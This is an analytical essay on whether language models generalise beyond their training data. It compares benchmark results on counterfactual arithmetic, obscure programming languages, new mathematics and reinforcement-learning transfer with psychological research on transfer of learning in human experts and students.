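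Two years later, *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found a similar result in models trained with RL. It tested models with 7 billion and 3 billion weights on problems whose premises contradict ordinary facts. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the smaller one's from 64.2% to 36.0%. The paper concludes that models "consistently default to reciting memorized knowledge". "Consistently" is too strong, because a model that always recited would get almost none of these problems right. Both models kept roughly 55% of their accuracy, so the comparison is no evidence that size helps. But both are tiny by current standards, and the result may not apply to the largest models. A model that can run code can avoid the problem in base 9 with one line of Python.

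Other bases could help separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) pairs ordinary sums with sums in bases such as 8, 9, 11 and 16. Base 16 is harder to learn from scratch than base 9 because it needs six extra digits, usually A to F, and a larger addition table. But programmers use base 16 routinely, while hardly anyone uses base 9, so better performance in base 16 would show the effect of exposure.

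Base 9 is not far outside a model's training. Many textbooks explain number bases, so the training data includes the general rule but little practice in base 9. Failures are therefore more informative, because the model has the rule and needs to change only one number in a familiar procedure. People would also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10, particularly if they had to answer quickly. The studies would be better evidence of a difference between models and people if they had measured how much a few minutes of practice helps each.

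### Programming in obscure languages

Sharma and Chopra's benchmark asks for programs in five languages that are deliberately awkward. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning. A Shakespeare program is the script of a play. Befunge-98 programs run in any direction across a grid, and Unlambda builds everything out of a few basic functions. Brainfuck has eight commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells and raise or lower the number in a cell by one. To print the letter A, whose code is 65, a Python programmer writes `print("A")`. A Brainfuck programmer can write

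`++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.`

which adds eight to a cell eight times, adds one more and prints the result.

The benchmark has 80 problems in four tiers of 20. The easy tier includes adding two numbers, and the hardest problems need classical algorithms. A program must pass all six hidden tests to count as a solution. Each of five models received the language's documentation with the problem, and the best model solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The best result in the obscure languages was nine of the 80 problems (11.2%), by GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. It had up to five attempts at each problem and saw the error messages between attempts. No model solved any problem above the easy tier.

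Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse mainly to scarce training data, but their numbers only partly support this. They group Befunge-98 with the better-covered languages and Whitespace with the scarcer ones, although Whitespace has more projects on GitHub. GPT-5.4 also did better in Shakespeare, with 11 projects, than in Whitespace, with 125. The models typically failed in Whitespace because they printed visible characters, even when instructed not to. That may have more to do with an ingrained tendency to print visible text than with the number of Whitespace programs in their training data. Sharma and Chopra accept that proving their explanation would take a controlled experiment, in which researchers invent a small language and vary how much of it they include in a model's training data.

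Three months after the benchmark first appeared, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, by Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, made the low scores look very different. It tested coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs, on the same 80 problems. The agents worked through the problems in order and could reuse what they had built. They could test their code as often as they liked before making up to three submissions.

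| Language | Projects on GitHub | GPT-5.4, up to five attempts | GPT-5.4 as a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | Not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often avoided writing the language directly. For Brainfuck, they wrote a Python program that generated the code, and corrected the Python when something went wrong. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed, and then wrote a generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited such generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 still solved many more than the five it had solved in the first study, and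 at least nine of its 29 must have been from above the easy tier.

The weaker agents lacked more than the idea of using a generator, since written advice to use one hardly helped them. A small library of ready-made Python parts, without any solutions, raised the number of Brainfuck problems solved from 12 to 64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 5 to 53 for GPT-5.4 mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom even with the library.

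An agent that writes Python to generate its Brainfuck code may not have generalised to Brainfuck at all, because it has turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. Good programmers do the same thing when they write a compiler, a program that translates a convenient language into an awkward one. The agent still had to find out how Brainfuck behaves before its generator could work. The problems are far from the training of a model that can only write text, but giving the same model a computer brings them much closer, so distance from training has to take into account the tools that the learner may use.

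Neither study tested a group of people who know only Python to see whether they would do better. One author wrote reference solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using the same documentation and an interpreter, a program that runs the code. That shows a person can do it, but this person chose to build a benchmark out of obscure languages and could test and revise, which is closer to the conditions the coding agents had. An ordinary Python programmer who had to write a whole Brainfuck program in five attempts would probably fail most of the harder problems too. Given an interpreter and a few weeks, she might solve many of them, and she would probably write a generator as well.

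Studies of easier switches between programming languages suggest that people's old habits get in their way. Shrestha, Botta and colleagues, in *Here We Go Again*, read 450 questions about 18 languages on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. They found 276 instances in which a false assumption from another language had caused the trouble. People who ask for help are already stuck, so this is not a rate for programmers in general. Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (1992), in *An Analysis of Novice Programmers Learning a Second Language*, observed beginners who knew some Pascal. When the new language was less like Pascal, they tended to do better by building a plan from the bottom up than by recalling one they knew. The models that printed visible characters in Whitespace had a similar problem with old habits.

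### New mathematics

A correct proof of an open problem seems to be the clearest example of going beyond the training data. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and the research organisation Epoch AI has put 68 that were still open into its FrontierMath Erdős set. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget.

However, a problem listed as open may already be solved in the literature. Sharma and Chopra cite a project in which an agent based on Google's Gemini worked on 700 conjectures that a database of Erdős problems still marked as open. It found solutions to 13 of them, of which five seemed to be new and eight were already published but missing from the database. Finding published solutions is useful, but it isn't evidence that a model can go beyond its training data.

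OpenAI made a much larger claim on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI says that the results without such a proof could contain errors. Mathematicians have had almost no time to examine the manuscripts. A successful Lean check establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still need to confirm that this statement matches the theorem in the manuscript and that nobody had proved it before. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of problems the model attempted.

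If most of the results hold up, they lie outside the training distribution in one sense, because nobody can train a model on a proof that does not yet exist. But this standard is very easy to meet, since even a pocket calculator can do a sum that no one has written down before.

On the other reading, the proofs fall within the training distribution because they recombine known techniques. Most human mathematics would then fall within it too, since mathematicians also work mainly by applying known methods to new questions. If extended far enough, this reading becomes impossible to refute, because every proof is ultimately a combination of axioms and rules of logic. Whether a proof counts as beyond the training distribution therefore depends on the level at which we describe it.

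A more informative measure is how far a proof's ideas are from existing work. A proof that follows the usual method of its field with harder calculations is close. One that uses a tool from a distant field, which nobody had thought relevant, is further away, because the problem did not indicate which tool to use. A proof that needs a new concept is further still. Specialists can usually tell these apart after reading the proof, although they may disagree about how surprising a connection was. The amount of search also matters. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting for 56 years. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose programs and an automatic scorer to select among them, so the discovery does not show what a model would produce in a few attempts.

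Mathematics is also a poor test of premise 2. Developers have trained models heavily on it because its answers are often easy to check. Someone who believes that training helps only on similar tasks can therefore accept all 722 results and say that the new theorems are similar to old ones. They would have more trouble explaining a model that became much better at an unrelated subject after training on mathematics.

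## How human expertise is built and how far it transfers

Teachers have long hoped that studying a demanding subject would make pupils better at unrelated ones, for instance that learning Latin would help them reason in mathematics. Psychologists have tested this idea for more than a century. Their results matter for the dispute about LLMs because a model's failure at something most people also cannot do does not show that the model differs from people.

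Psychologists call transfer "near" when two tasks have similar content, form and setting. For example, a person who can drive one car can usually drive another. Transfer is "far" when the tasks share little, as with Latin and mathematics.

### Shared elements

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, asked people to estimate the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and told them the true area after each guess. After one to two thousand guesses, the participants had become more accurate. They then estimated the areas of other shapes, at which they had improved less.

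Even within the practised range, the skill was uneven. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 and only 3.1 for areas of 42. That person had judged each size just ten times, so this gap could be luck, but Thorndike and Woodworth calculated odds of 7 to 1 that at least some of the gaps were real. They also had people practise marking every word that contained the letters e and s. They concluded that there is no general power of observation for such practice to strengthen.

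Their explanation was that practice at one task helps with another only if the two tasks share what they called identical elements. Suppose a woman notices that she always guesses too low and starts adding a little to each guess. She can do that with triangles as well as rectangles, so the habit is an element of both tasks. One participant did something like this, and was the only one who did not improve more on shapes similar to the practised ones than on other shapes.

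The theory fits much of the later evidence, but "element" is loosely defined. The steering wheel is an element shared by driving a car and driving a lorry. A lawyer who takes up chess keeps the habit of asking what the other side will do next, but it is not obvious whether that habit counts as a shared element. Almost any two tasks share something if we describe them generally enough. The same difficulty arose in deciding whether a task is new to an LLM.

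### What chess masters and a runner remember

A chess master who looks at a position from a game for five seconds can put most of the pieces back from memory. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, gave this test to three players, ranging from a master to a novice. In a companion article, Simon and Chase (1973) compared results across the ranks. Masters did nearly as well as grandmasters. Players one rank below master got about 72% of the pieces right, good amateurs about half, and novices about a third, or eight pieces. When the same pieces stood on random squares, everyone from master to novice remembered only three or four.

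The usual explanation is that a chess master sees familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, where a novice sees separate pieces. A common estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. Masters recall less when experimenters show them the mirror image of a position, which suggests that a chunk is a pattern on particular squares rather than a shape the player would recognise anywhere on the board.

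The original result for random positions was slightly overstated. When researchers combined similar experiments, they found that stronger players do remember more of a random position than weaker ones, though the advantage is much smaller than on real positions. This is probably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance and stronger players recognise them. The main conclusion still holds, because a general gift for remembering where things are would help just as much with random boards.

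Practice alone can take a person a long way in a narrow skill. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980), in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, trained a student, S.F., to repeat strings of digits, starting from a span of seven. Chase and Ericsson (1979) reported that he reached 38 digits after about six months and 70 a year later. After more than 230 hours of practice, he could repeat 79. Each extra digit took him over three hours of practice on average.

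S.F. was a long-distance runner, and he turned the digits into running times. For example, a runner might remember 3, 5, 1 and 4 as 3 minutes 51.4 seconds, a very fast time for a mile. This method seems unlikely to help with a list of letters, and even less likely to help with names or faces. S.F. resembles the student in Sutskever's comparison who has practised for only one kind of contest, so humans as well as machines can score at an expert level on one task without the skill transferring far to others.

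Skills do transfer when two tasks use the same material. Chase and Ericsson noted in a longer report that experts in mental arithmetic can usually repeat two or three times as many digits as other people, as a side effect of holding intermediate results in their heads. Expert telegraph operators could lag 15 to 20 words behind an incoming Morse message without losing any of it.

Ericsson and Charness (1994) report in *Expert Performance* that the best performers start supervised practice very young and keep up high daily levels of it for more than a decade. They argue that practice contributes more to expert performance, and inborn ability less, than people commonly believe. If so, comparisons of sample efficiency between experts and language models should count the whole decade of practice, not just the few cases an expert needs at the end of it.

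### Lessons in chess, music and memory

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of overall cognitive ability, either because chess makes people cleverer or because clever people take up chess. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, tried to separate these explanations with three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. Researchers in these experiments gave children and young adolescents lessons in chess or music, or exercises for working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time. They then tested them on other abilities, such as mathematics, reading and intelligence.

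All three kinds of training appeared to help a little, but how to interpret this depends largely on what the comparison group was doing. Children who start chess lessons may try harder on later tests because they expect to do better, or because the lessons are a novelty. Accounting for this requires an active control group, which starts some other new activity, rather than a passive one, which starts none.

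| Training | Gain in all studies | Gain over passive controls | Gain over active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | Not given | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The gains are measured in standard deviations, so a gain of 0.34 would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd, and a gain of 0.03 to about the 51st. For music and working memory, the gains over active controls were too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence behind the chess result is much weaker, because only one study had an active control group.

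Working memory exercises improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations, even against active controls. The gain on distant abilities was only about a ninth as large. Sala and Gobet do not report gains on the exercises themselves, so we cannot calculate the transfer ratio, which is the gain on untrained tasks divided by the gain on the trained task.

The result for music is still disputed. Bigand and Tillmann (2022), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed the data from a later meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet, which had found no overall effect of musical training in the better-designed studies. They found that the meta-analysis had left out near-transfer results for the music groups but not for the active control groups. After they corrected this, the effect of music was statistically significant. They still ask whether the effect is large enough to matter and whether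 the training caused it. They also accept that far transfer is generally rare, and cite a meta-analysis of meta-analyses that found no far transfer from cognitive training.

These studies count against the idea that hard mental work strengthens the mind as exercise strengthens a muscle. They are weaker evidence about transfer within a field, such as an engineer judging a bridge on unfamiliar ground, because they tested whether training improved an unrelated skill. The participants were also children taking lessons, not people with ten years' experience. If training an LLM on mathematics contests does nothing for its shopping advice, the comparison with people does not show a defect, because chess lessons do very little for children's reading either.

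### Sorting problems by principle

Experts seem to see their own field in more general terms than beginners do. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked people to sort physics problems into groups. Novices tend to group problems that share an object, such as a slope or a pendulum. Experts group them by the principle that solves them, such as conservation of energy, according to Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*. *Teaching the science of learning* illustrates this with three problems. Two look alike, but one of them shares its solving principle, conservation of energy, with the third.

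For example, a skier gliding down an icy slope and a child on a swing look quite different. If we ignore friction, the speed of both at the lowest point depends only on how far they have dropped:

v = √(2gh)

Here v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 metres per second squared) and h is the drop in height. A drop of two metres gives about 6.3 metres per second in either case. Someone who sorts the problems by appearance may look for two methods without recognising that one works for both.

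The sorting result is good evidence that experts represent problems by principle, and many later studies used the same kind of task. It is weaker evidence about how far their expertise transfers, because physics courses teach the conservation of energy explicitly and an expert has applied it to hundreds of problems. If we describe the problems by principle, the skier and the swing are both well within her training distribution. Bassok and Holyoak (1989) also point out, in a review of this research, that novices can recognise that a fairly broad range of problems share a solution.

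### The general and the tumour

A harder test requires people to apply an idea from one subject to another. In the radiation problem, a patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

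Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, first gave people a story with a similar solution. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress with roads leading to it from every side. The roads are mined so that small groups can pass safely but a large force would set off the explosives. He splits his army into small groups and sends one down each road, and they all arrive together.

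| What people had before the radiation problem | Told that it might help? | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | No | 8% |
| The general's attack, which they could reread | Yes | 76% |
| A similar story about a military parade | Yes | 49% |
| Their own plan for the attack, if it split up the army | Yes | 41% |
| The attack, memorised with two irrelevant stories | Yes | 92% |
| The attack, memorised with two irrelevant stories | No | 20% |
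| The attack, memorised alone | No | 41% |

The difference between 92% and 20% is the most striking. These two groups had memorised the same three stories and remembered the general's about equally well. They differed only in that one group was told that one of the stories might give a hint, but not which story or how. Only three of the 15 people who were not told this found even part of the solution, and perhaps only one of them used the story. So most of them probably had the knowledge they needed and could have applied it, but did not think to use it.

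In another experiment, starting on the problem before reading the story made no difference. Some people worked on the tumour problem for ten minutes, memorised the story, and then returned to the problem. Only 35% found the solution before getting the hint, and another 30% found it afterwards.

The groups were small, with 12 people who got the hint and 15 who did not, and everyone worked on the same problem, but the pattern has held up. Pedone and colleagues (2001) summarise this line of work as showing that about 10% of people solve the problem without a story, about 30% solve it with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50% solve it after the hint. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* repeated the comparison and also found a significant benefit from the hint.

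*Analogy*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the usual explanation that people search their memories by surface features, so a tumour reminds them of other illnesses rather than a fortress. It also notes that other researchers later disputed this account. One possible reason for caution is that the experiments supply the stories, a few minutes beforehand and as a test of memory, whereas an expert's own past cases may come to mind more easily.

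The hint matters when we compare people with LLMs. A prompt that gives a model an example and tells it to use that example puts the model in the position of the 92%. An engineer who remembers an old case without a reminder has done something harder. A fair comparison would give a hint to both the people and the model, or to neither.

### From algebra to physics

Whether people notice a connection may also depend on how they learned the material. Bassok and Holyoak (1989), in *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics*, used two school topics with the same underlying mathematics. An arithmetic progression in algebra goes up by the same amount at each step, just as the speed of an object with constant acceleration goes up by the same amount every second.

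value at step n: aₙ = a₁ + (n − 1)d

speed after t seconds: v = v₀ + at

In the algebra formula, a₁ is the first value and d is the amount added at each step. In the physics formula, v₀ is the starting speed and a is the acceleration. A boy whose allowance starts at 50 cents a week on his sixth birthday and rises by 25 cents every birthday gets 50 + 9 × 25 = 275 cents a week from his fifteenth. A train that starts at 30 metres per second and gains 5 metres per second every second reaches 30 + 7 × 5 = 65 metres per second after seven seconds.

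Twelve able ninth-grade pupils took part, none of whom had studied arithmetic progressions or acceleration. Six worked through a chapter on arithmetic progressions until they could solve all the problems in its test, and the other six did the same for acceleration. The next day the researchers gave each group three problems on the other topic, presenting them as a pretest for a new chapter.

The algebra pupils used their new method on 13 of the 18 physics problems. The physics pupils used theirs on only two of the 18 algebra problems, and the same girl solved both. In an earlier pilot study in ordinary classes, the algebra pupils applied their method to 72% of the physics problems, and none of the physics pupils applied theirs to algebra.

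Bassok and Holyoak think the difference comes from how schools teach the two topics. Algebra courses use neutral symbols and examples about savings, seats and metal rods, so pupils learn that the method works for anything that grows by a constant amount. Physics courses attach the formula to moving objects, with units such as metres per second. In another experiment, college students who had seen examples from only one area, such as money, still recognised that the algebra applied to motion. Varied examples were not essential, perhaps because years of word problems had already taught the students to ignore the story. Transfer from algebra to physics was worse when the physics problems appeared within a discussion of motion.

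The asymmetry in transfer between algebra and physics is hard to explain with the simplest version of Thorndike and Woodworth's theory. If the shared elements are in the tasks, the overlap is the same in both directions, so transfer should be too. The theory can still work if the elements are in what the learner has stored, but then comparing two tasks is not enough to predict transfer, whether the learner is a pupil or an LLM.

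Both groups in the study got 94% of the transfer problems right, so a test that counted only right answers, as most LLM benchmarks do, would have found no difference between them. But the physics pupils who missed the connection solved the algebra problems by general methods they already knew, often by adding one step at a time. This was slow for problems that asked for a total, which took them 3.89 minutes on average, compared with 2.07 minutes for the algebra pupils on the matching physics problem.

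### Learning the next thing faster

All the experiments so far measure only how well people do a new task straight away. Thorndike and Woodworth wrote in 1901 that practice at one task might not make a person any better at another, but might still help them improve at it more quickly. They did not test this.

Almost a century later, the educational psychologists John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued that transfer often shows in how fast people learn something new, as well as in what they can do immediately. A typical transfer test doesn't let people look anything up, ask a question or try again, though people at work can usually do all three.

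Suppose two people who know no Hungarian start learning it. One already speaks four other languages and the other speaks only English. On the first day both score zero, so there is no immediate transfer. If the person with four languages can hold a conversation after 600 hours and the other needs 1,000, her earlier learning has saved 40% of the time:

saving = (hours without the earlier training − hours with it) / hours without it

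The numbers are invented, but the formula shows why one kind of transfer can occur without the other. Immediate transfer is the difference between the learners' first scores, while faster later learning is a difference in how quickly their scores improve after that.

The psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki drew a related distinction between two kinds of expert. Routine experts carry out a set of procedures quickly and accurately. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedures work, so they can produce new ones when the old ones do not fit. Next Level Lab (2021), a research group at Harvard, gives the example of Malik, who has spent ten years making die-cast machine parts and knows his job well. If his factory switched to a metal that shrinks more as it cools, a routine expert might keep the old settings and get faulty parts. An adaptive expert would expect the moulds to need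 changing, although he might still need several attempts.

This distinction weakens any simple comparison between LLMs and human experts. S.F. would count as an expert on almost any test of digit memory, but we learn little from his case about how adaptive experts cope with change. When Sutskever and others say that people generalise well, they seem to have adaptive experts in mind.

There is some direct evidence that people can quickly put old knowledge to new use. In the radiation experiments, a one-sentence hint raised the success rate from 20% to 92%. The case of the girl who connected physics with algebra is also suggestive. She first noticed the connection on the second of her three algebra problems, about the width of a growing tree, when she said that the starting width was "like the beginning speed". On the next problem, about metal rods, she spoke of "the first amount", which is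 already close to the general idea that the algebra pupils had learned from their textbook. Bassok and Holyoak suggest that working out one analogy helps people form a more abstract rule that they can apply directly.

But this evidence comes from one pupil and two problems, and the hint told people where to look. Neither study measured how long an expert takes to become competent in a new field. Adaptive experts may also have been quick learners before they became experts, just as chess players may have been cleverer before they took up chess. Assigning people at random to different careers and testing them ten years later would help settle this, but it is impractical. Shorter randomised experiments are possible, but they would study people with weeks of training instead of years. Earlier learning can also hinder later learning, as it did for the programmers who carried false assumptions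 from one language to the next.

Premise 1, that human experts can handle cases well outside the range they trained on, therefore needs qualifying. The evidence supports it for new cases within an expert's field that follow a principle she knows, but not for distant fields she is meeting for the first time, where people usually do badly too. People may be much better than LLMs at relearning, so a fair test would be to give an expert and an LLM the same short period of instruction and practice in an unfamiliar field and compare how much each improves. For now, the claim that people would improve more rests more on everyday experience and a plausible theory than on controlled experiments with experts.

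## How far training on one task carries an LLM

According to Premise 2, training an LLM on a task improves it on similar tasks but does little for it on others. People's skills also mostly stay close to what they have practised, so this limit is evidence of a difference in kind only if it is much tighter for LLMs.

### Sutskever's two students

Sutskever illustrated the limit by describing to Patel two students who take up competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem he can find, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel guessed the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem there is and generate variations on them.

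When Patel asked what the second student had before her 100 hours of practice, Sutskever could only call it the "it" factor, which makes the analogy weaker than it looks. The second student seems promising because she needed so little practice, which suggests talent, and more practice would not take that talent away. The first student is also a person, so if models resemble him, they resemble a person who has specialised heavily. That is a difference of degree unless no amount of training could make a model like the second student.

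Patel thought developers could respond to narrow skills either by adding more training tasks or by looking for a way to make training on one task improve performance on others. A common sceptical reading of progress in 2025 is that developers mostly added tasks, so models became much better at coding and other things they were trained for but improved much less at everything else.

The transfer ratio measures this limit by dividing a model's gain on another task by its gain on the trained task. If training raises the model's score from 30% to 70% on the trained task and from 30% to 34% on another, the ratio is 4/40, or 10%. The neighbourhood limit predicts a high ratio for similar tasks and a ratio near zero for the rest. To test this prediction, researchers have to decide which tasks are similar before they see the results.

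### Training in one environment and testing in five

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used RL to train two small versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. They trained each model in one of five text-based environments and then tested it in all five. In WebShop, the model searches an online shop for a product that fits a description. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it makes items from the game Minecraft; in ALFWorld, it does household chores; and in BabyAI, it finds objects in a grid of rooms.

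Within an environment, training on easy tasks carried over very well to hard ones. Xi and colleagues classed tasks as easy or hard by how well the 7B model did on them before training. Training on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on easy tasks from 44.1 to 88.1 and on hard tasks from 17.4 to 77.5. The score rose more on the hard tasks (60.1 points) than on the easy ones (44.0 points), partly because the easy ones had less room for improvement. Both kinds of task use the same shop and commands, and learning to use them probably accounts for much of the gain on both.

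Across environments the gains were much smaller. These are the 7B model's scores:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Gain where trained | Average gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | | |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
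| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The larger model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others, a transfer ratio of about 8%. The 3B model's ratio was about 7%. The larger model's ratio is higher only because it gained less than the 3B model where it trained, while the two gained almost the same amount elsewhere. The difference is therefore not evidence that larger models transfer more.

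Individual results vary widely around the average. Training in SearchQA has a ratio of about 40%, mostly because it raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points. Xi and colleagues found that before training, the model pasted the whole instruction into WebShop's search bar and got a page of irrelevant products. After practising with a search engine in SearchQA, it searched for the important details and picked them out of the results. In Thorndike and Woodworth's terms, this skill is an element that the two tasks share.

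Training on BabyAI, by contrast, lowered the model's score on WebShop from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think that the model came to depend on this list, which WebShop does not provide.

How well training transfers also depends on the target task. Training in any of the other four environments improved the BabyAI score, by 10.6 points on average, about half the gain from training in BabyAI itself. For SearchQA and ALFWorld, training in other environments made no difference on average or slightly lowered the score. Xi and colleagues point out that BabyAI requires little background knowledge, whereas ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, so a model that gets the wording wrong cannot find out why.

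That detail is a reason not to treat the 8% as a measure of how well judgement transfers, because the environments differ in their commands as well as their subject matter. A model could learn to plan better in one environment and still score badly in the next because it phrases its commands incorrectly. A person taking the same tests would probably read the instructions, try a few commands and adjust. Adapting to new commands is also a kind of generalisation, but the ratio combines it with planning, so a reader cannot tell from the ratio which of the two failed.

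### What RL rewards

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model did in a successful attempt, including steps that had nothing to do with the success. In BabyAI, a model gets the reward whether it reads the list of actions or works out where the ball is, so the reward doesn't favour the habit that would also work in a shopping task.

This raises the question of whether RL adds abilities at all or only makes a model use the ones it has more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL by giving each of them many attempts at the same problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

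chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that before RL a model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. RL then makes the approach that works for A so common that the model no longer tries the one that works for B:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
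| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In this invented example, the trained model scores far higher than the original when each gets one attempt and far lower when each gets 128. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Given 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems before RL than after it.

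Lucky guesses do not explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The model had solved 25 of these before RL, and 24 of them had at least one solution with correct reasoning. The original models also already gave a reasonable probability to the steps that the trained models took. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did add new ways of reasoning.

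Yue and colleagues conclude that the original model sets an upper bound on what RL can achieve. That is a fair description of the models they tested, but we wouldn't usually call one success in 128 attempts an ability, and on long tasks, strengthening existing abilities can amount to adding a new one. If a model gets each step of a five-step task right 10% of the time, it will complete all five about once in 100,000 attempts. In practice nobody would see it do the whole task, even though it can already do each step some of the time. If RL raises its success rate on each step to 90%, the model will complete the task 59% of the time.

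### Combining skills

Several groups have tested whether RL can produce such combinations. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a word and g repeats its last letter, f(g(cat)) is "ttac". A model that knows both functions still has to learn to apply one to the result of the other. They found that RL could teach a model to combine functions it already knew, including in combinations and longer chains that were not in its training, and they count this as a new skill.

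In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL did well on separate mathematical skills, often scoring above 69%, but they usually failed on problems that required two of those skills together.

The type of practice seems to explain part of this disagreement. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models with 4 to 8 billion weights simple operations on lists and similar structures. Some models practised single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. Others practised sequences, such as inserting the 4, deleting the item at position 0, then inserting 5 at position 1 to get [2, 5, 4, 3]. Practising sequences also improved performance on single operations, but practising single operations did little for performance on sequences.

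Compounding errors explain some of this. A model that gets 95% of single operations right will complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time if its errors are independent. But He and colleagues found that models trained on single operations performed much like untrained ones as the task switched more often between inserting and deleting. The trained models had apparently not learned to carry the result of one operation into a different one. On tasks that split into branches whose results have to be merged, they scored almost zero, even though they could do the single operations nearly perfectly.

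A little practice at combining skills may be enough for RL to extend the ability to longer problems. In *Select and Improve* (2026), fine-tuning taught a model to solve problems with two parts, and RL then extended the skill to problems with three to five. Without the two-part examples, RL on the longer problems achieved nothing, even though the model had the separate skills. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by joining two existing ones and tested them on problems made from three. Compared with ordinary RL, this raised accuracy from 40.27% to 69.39% for a model with 4 billion weights and from 58.49% to 78.38% for one with 30 billion.

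The model also needs the separate skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) fine-tuned a version of Llama with about a billion weights on the separate skills and then used RL on combined problems. The resulting model solved 36.93% of problems in the test furthest from its training, compared with 10.46% for one that was only fine-tuned on combined problems. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) removed a third of the basic skills from a model's RL training, and the model did poorly on problems that needed them. Putting the skills back one at a time did not help much with longer problems, but putting them back in combinations did.

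Some things are also easier for a model to combine than others. After RL on programs that simulate moving objects, a model in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) solved 60–70% of problems that combined features it had seen only separately, compared with almost none before RL. The paper attributes the contrast with *OMEGA* to the type of task, because merging two parts of a simulation does not require a new line of reasoning. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 20 from 2, 3 and 4 with (2 + 3) × 4. What the model learned through RL carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to solutions with a structure it had not practised, although some lopsided structures remained difficult.

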